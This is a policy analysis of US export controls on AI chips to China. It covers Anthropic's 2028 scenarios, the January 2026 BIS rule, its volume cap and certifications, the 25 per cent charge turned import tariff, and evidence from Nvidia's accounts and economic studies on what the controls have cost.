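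Anthropic updated the argument in May 2026 with two hypothetical scenarios for 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, the US government closes the loopholes on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a breakthrough that American companies release in 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then makes up the difference by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres around the world.

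In both scenarios, the outcome depends on American policy. Anthropic leaves out the scenario many critics expect, in which Washington tightens the controls and Chinese developers keep up anyway. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accused the company of unfounded confidence and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic concedes one of Mueller's points, that the competition has no finish line, but it still sees 2026 as a rare chance to pull away.

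### Military denial, a general lead and a decisive period

Supporters of the controls have different aims. The most modest is to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons and intelligence systems today. This can be urgent even if much more powerful AI is years away. Michael Horowitz, another CFR fellow, writes in CFR's collection that the contest for markets will be long but military competition could peak sooner, because many American commanders believe Xi Jinping wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027.

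To justify the controls on military grounds, defenders would have to show that they leave the PLA short of chips. That is hard because a government can supply its army first. If the controls took away nine-tenths of China's compute, the remaining tenth might still be more than the PLA needed, and the shortage would fall on civilian users such as Alibaba's customers. Amodei did not think the controls were meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Defenders usually reply that the PLA depends on the quality of civilian AI, but that is a reason to hold back China's whole AI industry.

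If the aim is a general lead in AI, economic as well as military, the controls are meant to hold back the whole industry. Sullivan's 2022 speech, which reflects this aim, came before OpenAI released ChatGPT and did not mention superintelligence. American Compass likewise treats AI as a general-purpose technology whose benefits, from drug discovery to logistics, grow with the compute available. This case does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, but it does require evidence that the compute gap will persist and that it produces better AI in actual use. Persistence becomes harder to show over time, because China has longer to improve its own chips.

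Amodei's unipolar world is a more ambitious goal, which is to be ahead during a short period that determines the balance of power for much longer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes such a strategy, in which export controls restrict China's compute while industrial policy and foreign partnerships expand America's, so that the United States reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

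This version holds only if transformative AI is close, AI speeds up AI research, the leader can turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one, and the controls hold in the meantime. If all of that is true, the state of China's chip factories in 2035 hardly matters, and the objection that controls encourage China to build its own chips is weak. If transformative AI is decades away, that objection is much stronger, and the United States may have given up a market for a lead that does not last.

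Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports that Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or about to reach a plateau. But Sullivan had objected when Trump approved sales of the H200. According to Phillips-Robins, he told the New York Times that "we are literally handing away our advantage."

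### What is good for a chip seller

Defenders of the controls answer the economic case by arguing that Nvidia's interests can differ from the country's. American Compass argues, in effect, that because of the security externality, a sale can be rational for Nvidia and still harm the United States. It concludes that the decision is for "policymakers, not CEOs".

That is a good reason to let the government decide, but it does not show that the government should refuse. American Compass tries to settle the matter by comparing Nvidia's extra revenue with the trillions of dollars that analysts expect AI computing power to be worth. This comparison is unfair because those trillions are the value of AI as a whole. It should count only the part that the United States would lose by selling chips to China.

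A more specific reply is that the sales would hurt other American companies. Laura Hiscott argues in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) that advocates of exports have drawn the wrong lesson from Huawei's success in 5G. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software too, whereas a buyer of Nvidia's chips can run any model on them. Of the 103 Chinese models from 2024 that she cites, 100 were trained on American hardware, so Nvidia's market share in China did not make Chinese users depend on American AI.

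*The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that executives at leading American AI developers expected H200 sales to bring them new competition from firms such as Alibaba. This supports Hiscott's argument and gives Anthropic a commercial reason to favour the controls. But Anthropic also has interests that weigh against supporting them. *Davos 2026* (eWeek, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans, two months before Amodei publicly attacked Nvidia's sales to China, to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

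While chips are scarce, some of the revenue from selling H200s to China would replace revenue from other sales. IFP explains that the H200 competes with Blackwell chips for high-bandwidth memory, manufacturing capacity and advanced packaging, which joins the parts together, so making H200s for China can mean fewer Blackwells for American buyers.

Hiscott also proposes that American companies rent out computing power instead of selling the hardware. They would earn ongoing income, and they could check who their customers were, watch for dangerous uses and cut off access. Just Security favours a similar shift towards cloud services and exports of American AI models. But Hiscott suggests that the government could bar China from renting, and Anthropic wants to end Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres. Renting may be a safer way to serve the rest of the world, but with those restrictions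 it would not replace the revenue Nvidia loses in China.

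## The case for selling older chips on conditions

The Trump administration has largely adopted a position between a ban and an open market, in which American firms may sell China chips that are at least a generation old, in limited numbers and to buyers who pass certain checks. The aim is to keep Chinese developers on American technology while American developers have better hardware. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, see this as a return to the logic of the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. They cite a report that the administration planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", and note that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended sales of the H20 by calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

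President Trump said the new policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". An open market would serve most of those aims at least as well. The middle position therefore also depends on the argument that selling the right chips in the right numbers can make the United States safer.

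### Dependence as leverage

The dependence would come mainly from CUDA. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* notes that CUDA supports popular software toolkits such as PyTorch and JAX, whereas Huawei's counterpart, CANN, natively supports Huawei's own toolkit, MindSpore. Because switching between CUDA and CANN is costly, ITIF sees the demand for H200s as a chance to keep China "on the hook".

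Washington could then threaten to stop deliveries. A cut-off would not disable the chips already in China, so the strength of the threat depends on how many more chips Chinese companies need. A company that owns 100,000 H200s and plans to buy another 100,000 within a year would lose half the compute it was counting on, while one that had already bought all 200,000 would lose nothing until its chips needed replacing. A cap on sales volume helps preserve this leverage by making it harder to stockpile.

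Some of ITIF's other reasons for allowing the sales weaken this one. It argues that China has a surplus of computing capacity, with about a quarter of the world's total against 44 per cent for the United States, and that electricity limits AI more than chips do. It also treats Huawei's systems as serious competitors, including one that links 384 weaker processors to rival an Nvidia system of 72. If China can manage that well without H200s, selling them does little harm, but the threat to withhold them is also weak. Phillips-Robins and Tan count only AI processors, weighted by effectiveness, and put the American advantage in installed compute at roughly 10 to 1. Their figures make both the threat and the case against selling much stronger.

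Leverage may also be worth little if Beijing doubts that Washington would use it. A credible threat can deter without being carried out, but the administration quickly reversed its H20 ban, which suggests that it might not sustain a cut-off. Nvidia would also lose money in any cut-off, and the more it sold in China, the harder it would lobby against one. Huang told House investigators in December 2026 that the Chinese market his company had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Beijing has restricted purchases of the chips, so it would apparently rather do without many of them now than be vulnerable later.

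### Visibility, standards and Taiwan

BIS learns more from a legal sale than from a smuggled one, including who wants the chips, how many they want and which customers will use them remotely. Congress could publish a buyer-by-buyer account of approvals in November 2026 because suppliers had applied for licences. But this information becomes less reliable once the chips arrive, since American officials need Chinese cooperation to inspect a data centre in China. A buyer with licensed chips can also hold smuggled ones.

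Market share is also supposed to let American firms set technical standards. If most developers write for CUDA, rival chip designers have to imitate it or persuade customers to rewrite their software, and Nvidia decides how the platform develops. This influence does not extend to the AI models, as Hiscott's comparison with 5G showed.

The argument about Taiwan also relies on China's dependence on American chips, but it does not require Washington to make a threat. A Chinese invasion or blockade would probably halt TSMC's production of Nvidia's chips. If Chinese AI companies relied on those chips, Beijing would damage its own AI industry by attacking. If the United States keeps the chips from China, an attack would set back American AI much more than Chinese AI, and a Chinese government that expected AI to decide the balance of power might even count that as a reason to attack.

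The logic is sound, but the effect is probably small. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI industry, and a government prepared to accept the casualties and sanctions of a war would be unlikely to hold back over a shortage of processors. A war would already threaten the other chips that Chinese electronics companies buy from TSMC, and losing a few hundred thousand H200s as well would not add much. AI chips would matter to a decision about war only if China bought most of them from American firms, which a tight cap on volume would prevent.

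### The January 2026 rule

The administration's version of the policy is the rule the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2026. Under its two technical limits, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Bandwidth matters especially for inference, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's numbers from memory.

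The threshold is somewhat above the level of the H200, though people often describe it as H200-level. The H200 scores about 15,800 and has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, scores about 20,900, just under the first limit, and has a bandwidth of roughly 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000, far above that limit.

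The limits do not rise as technology improves. Nvidia was shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by November 2026, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing. The H200 is now two generations old. The policy will become stricter every year if BIS leaves the limits alone, but China's chips will improve at the American pace if it raises them with each generation.

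A chip within the limits qualifies for case-by-case review only if the exporter supplies a set of certifications. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The presumption of denial still applies to exports without the certifications, to chips shipped to China directly from abroad, and to sales to Chinese-owned companies in most other countries.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. This responds to IFP's point that H200s compete with Blackwells for scarce inputs. The diversion clause covers only foundries, the factories that make the processors, although IFP was also worried about memory. A sale that caused a memory shortage would break the rule only if the shortage delayed an American order.

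Shipments of each product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in total processing power and counts American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered two million H200s to American users over several years, it could export one million, and it could send them all in one year.

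Each product also has its own cap, so a firm that used up its allowance of H200s could apply to sell the older H100. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China, such as the H20, would have an allowance of zero because no American customer had bought it. The allowance for an old chip stops growing when American customers stop buying it.

The customer checks mainly cover military use and remote access. The exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to military or military-intelligence users or be used for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers. It must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

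If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may share the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) with anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Many Chinese developers publish their models. Read literally, this condition would stop those that rent H200s from doing so without permission, so BIS will have to give permission often or the condition will be hard to enforce.

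Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. These tests can show that a shipment contains H200s and not something more powerful, but not what the buyer will do with them. For that, BIS relies largely on information the Chinese buyer gives the exporter. Under the rule, BIS will confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule doesn't name any.

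In the first licences, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s.

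The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, objected that Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The BIS rule has its own definition of a military user, so a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting that definition. Anyone who believes that military-civil fusion makes the distinction between military and civilian users meaningless will find the customer checks inadequate, however carefully BIS applies them.

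Approvals have so far led to few shipments. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

### Whether the cap is too loose

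Phillips-Robins and Tan welcome a limit on volume but think this one is too generous. They estimate that it could allow as many as 2 million sales. An H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, so 2 million of them would equal about 2.6 million 910Cs. The higher of the two estimates they cite for Huawei's entire production of AI chips in 2025 is about 800,000.

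Defenders of the rule can reply that the cap only sets a maximum. BIS still reviews each application, and it approved about a quarter of the chips that exporters asked to sell. But BIS can change how strictly it reviews applications, and deliveries are low partly because of Beijing. The cap would matter most if Beijing let its companies buy freely and an American administration wanted to sell, but even then it would not limit sales much.

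Phillips-Robins and Tan would replace it with two limits. The one on quality would let American firms sell chips that match the latest ones China can make in commercial quantities. Prototypes would not count, so a Chinese company could not raise the limit by building a handful of excellent chips. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei using equal hardware and better software, while Chinese developers would no longer benefit automatically from American progress in chip design.

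The H200 would fail this test today, since it exceeds the 910C in both processing power and memory bandwidth. The H20 has about a fifth of the 910C's processing power but more memory bandwidth, so officials would have to decide which measure mattered more.

A chip no better than Huawei's still adds to China's total compute if Huawei cannot make enough of its own, so Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest limiting quantity as well as quality. They would let the American advantage in installed compute fall slightly, from about 10 to 1 to perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. If the American stock stayed the same, China's could grow by 11 per cent at 9 to 1, or by 25 per cent at 8 to 1. Chinese-made and smuggled chips would use up part of that allowance, but American firms could sell more as the American stock grew.

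John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed a stricter version that would allow sales only while the American advantage was at least 10 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the current ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, so it is unclear whether the rule would allow any sales now. If the ratio is 12 to 1, China could add a fifth to its stock before sales had to stop. If it is 9 to 1, American firms could sell nothing.

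That uncertainty would be hard to reduce. The administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of the outside estimate, and nobody knows the rate of smuggling precisely. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to produce an estimate every year, but Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are equipped for this kind of commercial analysis. Chips sold because of a bad estimate would also keep working for years after someone corrected it. Phillips-Robins and Tan advise officials to decide first whether selling too much or too little would be worse, and to set the ratio accordingly.

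A national ratio is closer to what matters for the security case because it counts all of China's compute. The existing cap compares Chinese and American purchases of the same older chip, so its 2-to-1 ratio isn't directly comparable to the national ratio of 10 to 1. The cap's advantage is that BIS can check compliance against a company's own shipping records.

### How an export charge became an import tariff

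In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling two weaker chips in China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. That December President Trump settled on 25 per cent for the H200. Huang testified that Trump had asked for 50 per cent and that he himself had proposed 15.

The US Constitution makes such a charge legally awkward, because it forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State". The government may charge exporters for a service, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that a charge based on the cargo's value was a tax, not a fee for using the ports. A share of revenue also rises with value. Huang described the 25 per cent as a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology", according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), but a laboratory that tests a sample from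 each batch is unlikely to spend thousands of dollars per chip. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars BIS from charging for processing a licence application.

The administration's solution was to collect the money when the chips enter the United States. Nvidia would otherwise have no need to bring chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers through America, but the January rule limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States and requires the tests to take place there. At about the same time, the administration imposed a semiconductor tariff under Section 232, a provision of a 1962 trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. A legal summary on JD Supra treats the two measures together, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds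 as the export rule.

A chip on its way from Taiwan to China enters the United States, incurs a 25 per cent tariff, is tested and leaves again. Under American law, the government ordinarily refunds most of the duty on imported goods that are later exported, so the tariff raises money only if the government withholds the refund. The BIS rule does not mention the tariff.

A court might accept this as an import tariff, or it might rule that it is in substance an export tax, because the goods enter the country only to leave it. The companies that pay it would be the obvious plaintiffs, but they also need the administration's licences. Huang told the committees that Nvidia would comply with a charge that went through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry. The arrangement may therefore survive because nobody with a strong claim wants to challenge it.

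### What the charge raises

Suppose an H200 sells for $25,000, a round figure for illustration. The government then receives $6,250 per chip.

| H200s sold | Sales revenue | 25 per cent charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $250 million | $62.5 million |
| 100,000 | $2.5 billion | $625 million |
| 580,000 | $14.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $25 billion | $6.25 billion |
| 2,000,000 | $50 billion | $12.5 billion |

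A volume of 100,000 is about the most that a single Chinese company may buy under its American licence (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). BIS had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s by May 2026, and 2 million is the upper estimate of what the cap allows. Even 2 million sales in one year would bring in only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the roughly $5 trillion in federal revenue. Every figure in the table would be a fifth lower at a price of $20,000 and a fifth higher at $30,000. The tariff would also raise less if Nvidia declared a value at import below the final sale price, because the tariff is based on the declared value.

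The revenue share has raised very little. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the August 2025 licences, so a 15 per cent share would have come to $9 million. Nvidia may not have paid even that, since Huang testified that the company had never paid the government a fee or a percentage of revenue before the 25 per cent charge.

Nvidia's accounts give a rough ceiling for H200 sales to China. In August 2026 the company said for the first time that it had sold some H200s to Chinese customers, and BigGo Finance reports that these made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue for the quarter. Nvidia put that revenue at $89.0 billion, so H200 sales to China were below $890 million, or fewer than 36,000 chips at $25,000 each. A 25 per cent charge on those sales would be below about $223 million.

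The figure could be much lower, and it could also differ somewhat because the tariff is due at import, not at sale. In the same report, Nvidia wrote off $400 million of excess H200 stock, more than the government can have collected on the quarter's sales. In its November outlook, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China for the following quarter.

### Whether a charge puts security up for sale

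Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang's testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale". Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the China committee, had said of the 15 per cent deal in 2025 that the country should not gamble with its security to raise revenue. Huang answered that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift" to American industry. That explains why Nvidia was willing to pay, but it does not address Meeks's concern about national security.

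A better reply is that the charge does not affect whether a sale is safe. If BIS applies its rule properly, it refuses a dangerous sale no matter how much the exporter would pay, and the charge only takes a share of the profit from a safe one. This reading fits the BIS rule, which does not make approval depend on revenue, but not the president's announcement, which offered the sales in exchange for the money.

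The concern is that an administration earning money from each licensed chip has a reason to approve more of them and to raise the performance limit. The sums are too small to matter much to the federal budget, but they can matter to a president who wants to advertise a deal. Huang has said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 per cent on Blackwell chips, so the same arrangement could extend to better hardware. Nobody in these negotiations seems to have asked whether a charge could ever be large enough to cover the harm from a sale.

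Nvidia's own figures cast doubt on Huang's claim to Meeks that a 50 per cent charge would make it very difficult for the company to make a profit. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 per cent in the quarter it reported in November, and it expected operating expenses of about $11 billion on revenue of $130 billion in the next one. At that margin, an H200 sold in China for $25,000 would cost about $6,300 to make. A 50 per cent charge would take $12,500 and overheads about $2,100, leaving Nvidia about $4,100. The margin on Chinese sales may be lower than usual, but it would have to be much lower for Huang to be right.

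ITIF objects to the charge for the opposite reason to Meeks. It supports the sales because they bring American firms money for research and keep Chinese customers away from Huawei, and the charge works against both aims. If Nvidia absorbs the 25 per cent, it has less to spend on research. If it passes the whole charge on to customers, it has to raise the price of a $25,000 chip by a third, to about $33,300, to be left with the same amount. Beijing is spending tens of billions of dollars to support its own chipmakers. ITIF would drop the charge and use trade talks to press China to let its companies buy American chips.

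## What the controls have cost American firms

Critics of the controls often quote two estimates of their cost. One, $130 billion, is a fall in market value after BIS listed particular Chinese companies. The other, $77 billion, comes from a model in which American firms stop selling China any chips at all. Neither measures the cost of the AI chip rules. Nvidia's accounts are more relevant, although they describe the industry's most profitable company during a boom.

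### Suppliers of listed companies

The $130 billion estimate comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. One of its four authors, Macchiavelli, questioned the controls in the CSIS debate. The researchers collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List or two related lists, and used a database of commercial relationships to find the American companies that supplied them. Their share-price sample covers 156 suppliers and 250 of these additions between 2010 and 2022.

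For each event they used the way the supplier's shares normally moved with the wider market to predict their performance, then compared the prediction with what happened around the announcement. Over the next 20 days the shares did about 2.5 per cent worse than predicted, with most of the fall in the first few days. That is a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier, and multiplying by 156 gives roughly $130 billion.

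This total covers listings over 13 years, so it is not an annual cost. It measures lost market value, which reflects the profits investors expect far into the future, so adding it to lost sales or profits would count the same damage twice.

Part of the loss may also have been temporary. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (2025), Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that share prices fell further, by 3.6 per cent, for suppliers held by mutual funds, and that actively managed funds sold those shares immediately. Crosignani and colleagues have since reported that the prices later recover. They offer two explanations. The rush to sell may have pushed prices too low, in which case part of the $130 billion was never a loss of expected profit. Or investors may now want a higher return for holding a riskier share, which is a real cost to the supplier because it makes raising money more expensive.

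The company accounts are better evidence of lasting harm. Crosignani and colleagues compared suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had listed with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. Relative to the other firms, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent, while their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks also lent the affected suppliers less and charged them more for loans.

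Their capital spending did not fall significantly, which the authors took as a sign that long-term prospects had not changed much. That is somewhat reassuring for companies with factories, but less so for a company like Nvidia, which pays TSMC to make its chips and whose future depends on research.

The suppliers also failed to replace the customers they lost. Compared with similar firms, they cut ties 50 to 75 per cent more often with Chinese companies that BIS had not listed, and formed at least 60 per cent fewer new relationships in China. Over three years they gained no significant number of American customers, and the share of their customers in allied countries did not rise. These figures count relationships, not sales, so they exclude larger orders from existing customers. But the fall in revenue suggests that such orders did not make up for the lost sales.

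For the comparison of accounts, the authors left out 17 cases in which a company's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This probably makes the average effect look somewhat larger. They report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

The larger difficulty is applying the study to AI chips. It covers suppliers in every industry, and a listing cuts them off from one named customer. The 2022 rules barred one kind of product from a whole country, which could do more harm, but other customers were waiting to buy that product. R Street, a think tank that opposes the MATCH Act, presents the figures as the effect of "current export controls". CSIS made a similar mistake in *Collateral Damage*, which ties the 2.5 per cent fall to the announcement of 7 October 2022.

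An index of 30 large chip companies fell by 8 per cent after that announcement and by 3 per cent after the October 2023 update, but CSIS notes that it then recovered. These figures are also not adjusted for whatever else moved the market in those weeks.

### Evidence from the Russia controls

*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper by Basker and Kamal (2026), uses records of individual export transactions to show that the share of American exports subject to some control doubled between 2010 and 2024. To find out how controls affect exporters, Basker and Kamal studied the restrictions the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014.

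American companies became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, as intended. But the affected companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. If they had just redirected the lost sales to other buyers, their exports to other countries should have risen.

One possible reason is that an exporter might give up a foreign sales office that no longer pays for itself. Another is that it might become cautious about any customer who could resell to Russia. Neither would matter much to Nvidia, whose largest customers are a few American cloud companies. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* is therefore a better guide to how controls affect an ordinary exporter than to how they affect Nvidia.

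### A model of a complete break

The $77 billion figure comes from *Decoupling Risks*, ITIF's 2025 model of a full break with China. Chinese customers bought $151.3 billion of chips of all kinds in 2024, and American firms supplied 50.7 per cent of them. Losing all those sales would cost the American firms $76.7 billion, or 24 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

American chip firms spent 17.7 per cent of revenue on research that year. ITIF applies the same percentage to the lost sales and concludes that research spending would fall by about $14 billion from $56 billion, again 24 per cent. Jobs would also fall by about 24 per cent, or more than 80,000. The model assumes that firms cut research in proportion to lost sales, so it cannot show whether they cut research when they lose sales.

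ITIF calls this assumption conservative, arguing that firms usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. Its own figures are weak evidence for the opposite. The share averaged 18.3 per cent over the ten years to 2024 and was lower in 2024, when worldwide chip sales reached a record. Research teams are hard to rebuild, so a company that expects to recover has good reason to keep them through a bad year.

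The estimate also covers far more than AI chips. Memory chips account for $20.1 billion of the lost sales, and logic chips, which include AI processors, for $26.3 billion. In one of the milder cases ITIF modelled, the United States would block sales only to a list of companies, and American firms would lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue, or $7.7 billion in sales, and about $1 billion in research.

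These figures are also a poor measure of what the present rules have cost. The chip controls were already in force in 2024, so the $77 billion consists of sales that American firms were still making despite them. It includes sales that a much wider ban could take away, but not the AI chips that Nvidia could no longer sell.

### Research spending during the AI boom

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, examined whether the controls had reduced American firms' research spending, using the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. Schumacher used what managers had told investors to sort the companies into those affected by the 2019 listing of Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 controls, and the rest. He compared research spending in the two years before and after each measure.

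After the Huawei listing, spending rose by about 30 per cent at both affected and unaffected companies. After the 2022 controls, it rose by 68 per cent at affected companies and 27 per cent at others. Schumacher found no case after 2019 of managers reporting that the controls had reduced innovation, and managers were similarly confident after 2022.

The controls did not cause the extra spending. Schumacher gives the AI boom and government subsidies for chipmaking as likely explanations. The companies that the 2022 rules affected were, almost by definition, the ones selling hardware for AI data centres, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the rules came out. Without the controls, the same companies might have raised research spending by 80 per cent instead of 68, and the study could not detect that difference.

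Schumacher's study has two smaller weaknesses. It uses the companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it would miss a firm that had shrunk enough to drop out. It also counts redesigns such as the H20 as research, although their main purpose was to satisfy American regulations.

Even so, the result is some evidence against the "death spiral" of falling sales and research that CSIS described as a worst case in *Collateral Damage*. Such a spiral would eventually shrink research budgets, but two years after the rules began, budgets at the most exposed firms showed no sign of falling. Schumacher warns, however, against treating his findings as a reason to expand the controls without limit.

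### Nvidia's losses

The April 2025 ban on the H20 caused the clearest loss. Nvidia first warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge for chips in stock and parts it had promised to buy, then recorded $4.5 billion because it managed to reuse some of the materials. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban began, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one.

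Those figures imply that the H20 was on course to bring in perhaps $30 billion a year. In May 2025, Huang told investors that a $50 billion Chinese market was effectively closed to American industry. By December 2026, a month after he resigned as chief executive, he put the market at about $100 billion a year.

Neither number is a record of lost sales. Nvidia's revenue from China in the year to January 2025, the last full year before the H20 ban, was about $17 billion, including chips for video games. Nvidia would have needed permission to sell much better chips to reach $50 billion, and Beijing would have had to let Chinese companies buy them. If Beijing would have held sales down anyway, the controls are responsible for only part of the gap between $17 billion and $50 billion.

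Meanwhile, Nvidia has grown very quickly with almost no data-centre chip sales in China. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that Nvidia's sales of these chips in China were essentially zero in the quarter to October 2025. A year later, Nvidia announced that its total revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue | Data-centre chip sales to China |
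|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion | Almost none |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | Below $0.9 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | No separate forecast | None |

The $2.4 billion came from licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave the figure in November, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 96,000 H200s, far more than in the previous quarter. The government's 25 per cent charge could have reached $600 million. Kress then said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments. She did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

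Those sales made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and the company expected to do well without them. It forecast 12 per cent higher revenue for the next quarter. Part of the increase comes from an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, but revenue per week would still rise by about 4 per cent. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the following financial year from 70 to about 75 per cent, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

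The controls may still have cost American firms money, since a company can double its revenue and still miss profitable sales. But Nvidia's finances undercut the claim that it needs Chinese revenue to pay for research. In the October quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, while its operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion. It could have doubled those expenses and still returned almost $19 billion. Nvidia has plenty of cash, so if it is doing less research than it would with access to China, the likely reason is that some projects look less profitable without Chinese customers.

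### Whether a blocked chip finds another buyer

The cost of a ban to Nvidia depends on what happens to the chips it would have sold. As a hypothetical example, suppose Nvidia can get 100 chips made in a quarter for $6,000 each and sells them for $25,000 each. Chinese companies want ten of them.

If American buyers would take all 100 chips at that price, a ban costs Nvidia nothing, because Nvidia would earn $2.5 million either way. Lifting the ban would leave American buyers with 90 chips. If American buyers want only 90, the ban costs Nvidia ten sales, worth $250,000 in revenue and $190,000 in profit, and lifting it would take no chips away from American buyers.

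Critics who count a blocked export as a lost sale assume that no other buyer wanted the chip. Defenders who say that exports deprive American buyers assume the opposite, so the two sides cannot both be right about the same chip.

There is strong evidence that AI chips are scarce. Bonifield's *Nvidia q3 2026 earnings data center revenue* reports that Nvidia described some of its AI chips as "sold out" in November 2025, when it was selling almost nothing to Chinese data centres. In the latest quarter, its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. A company commits that much money to parts only if it expects to sell what it makes from them. IFP's argument that making H200s for China means fewer Blackwells depends on such a shortage.

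CSIS has argued the opposite, that H200s use separate supply chains and so do not take chips from American buyers. The argument is more convincing for Rubin than for Blackwell. Rubin uses a newer TSMC production process and a newer type of memory than the H200, whereas Blackwell uses a closely related process and the same type of memory. Even Rubin's supply chain is not fully separate, because memory makers divide their factory space between the two types.

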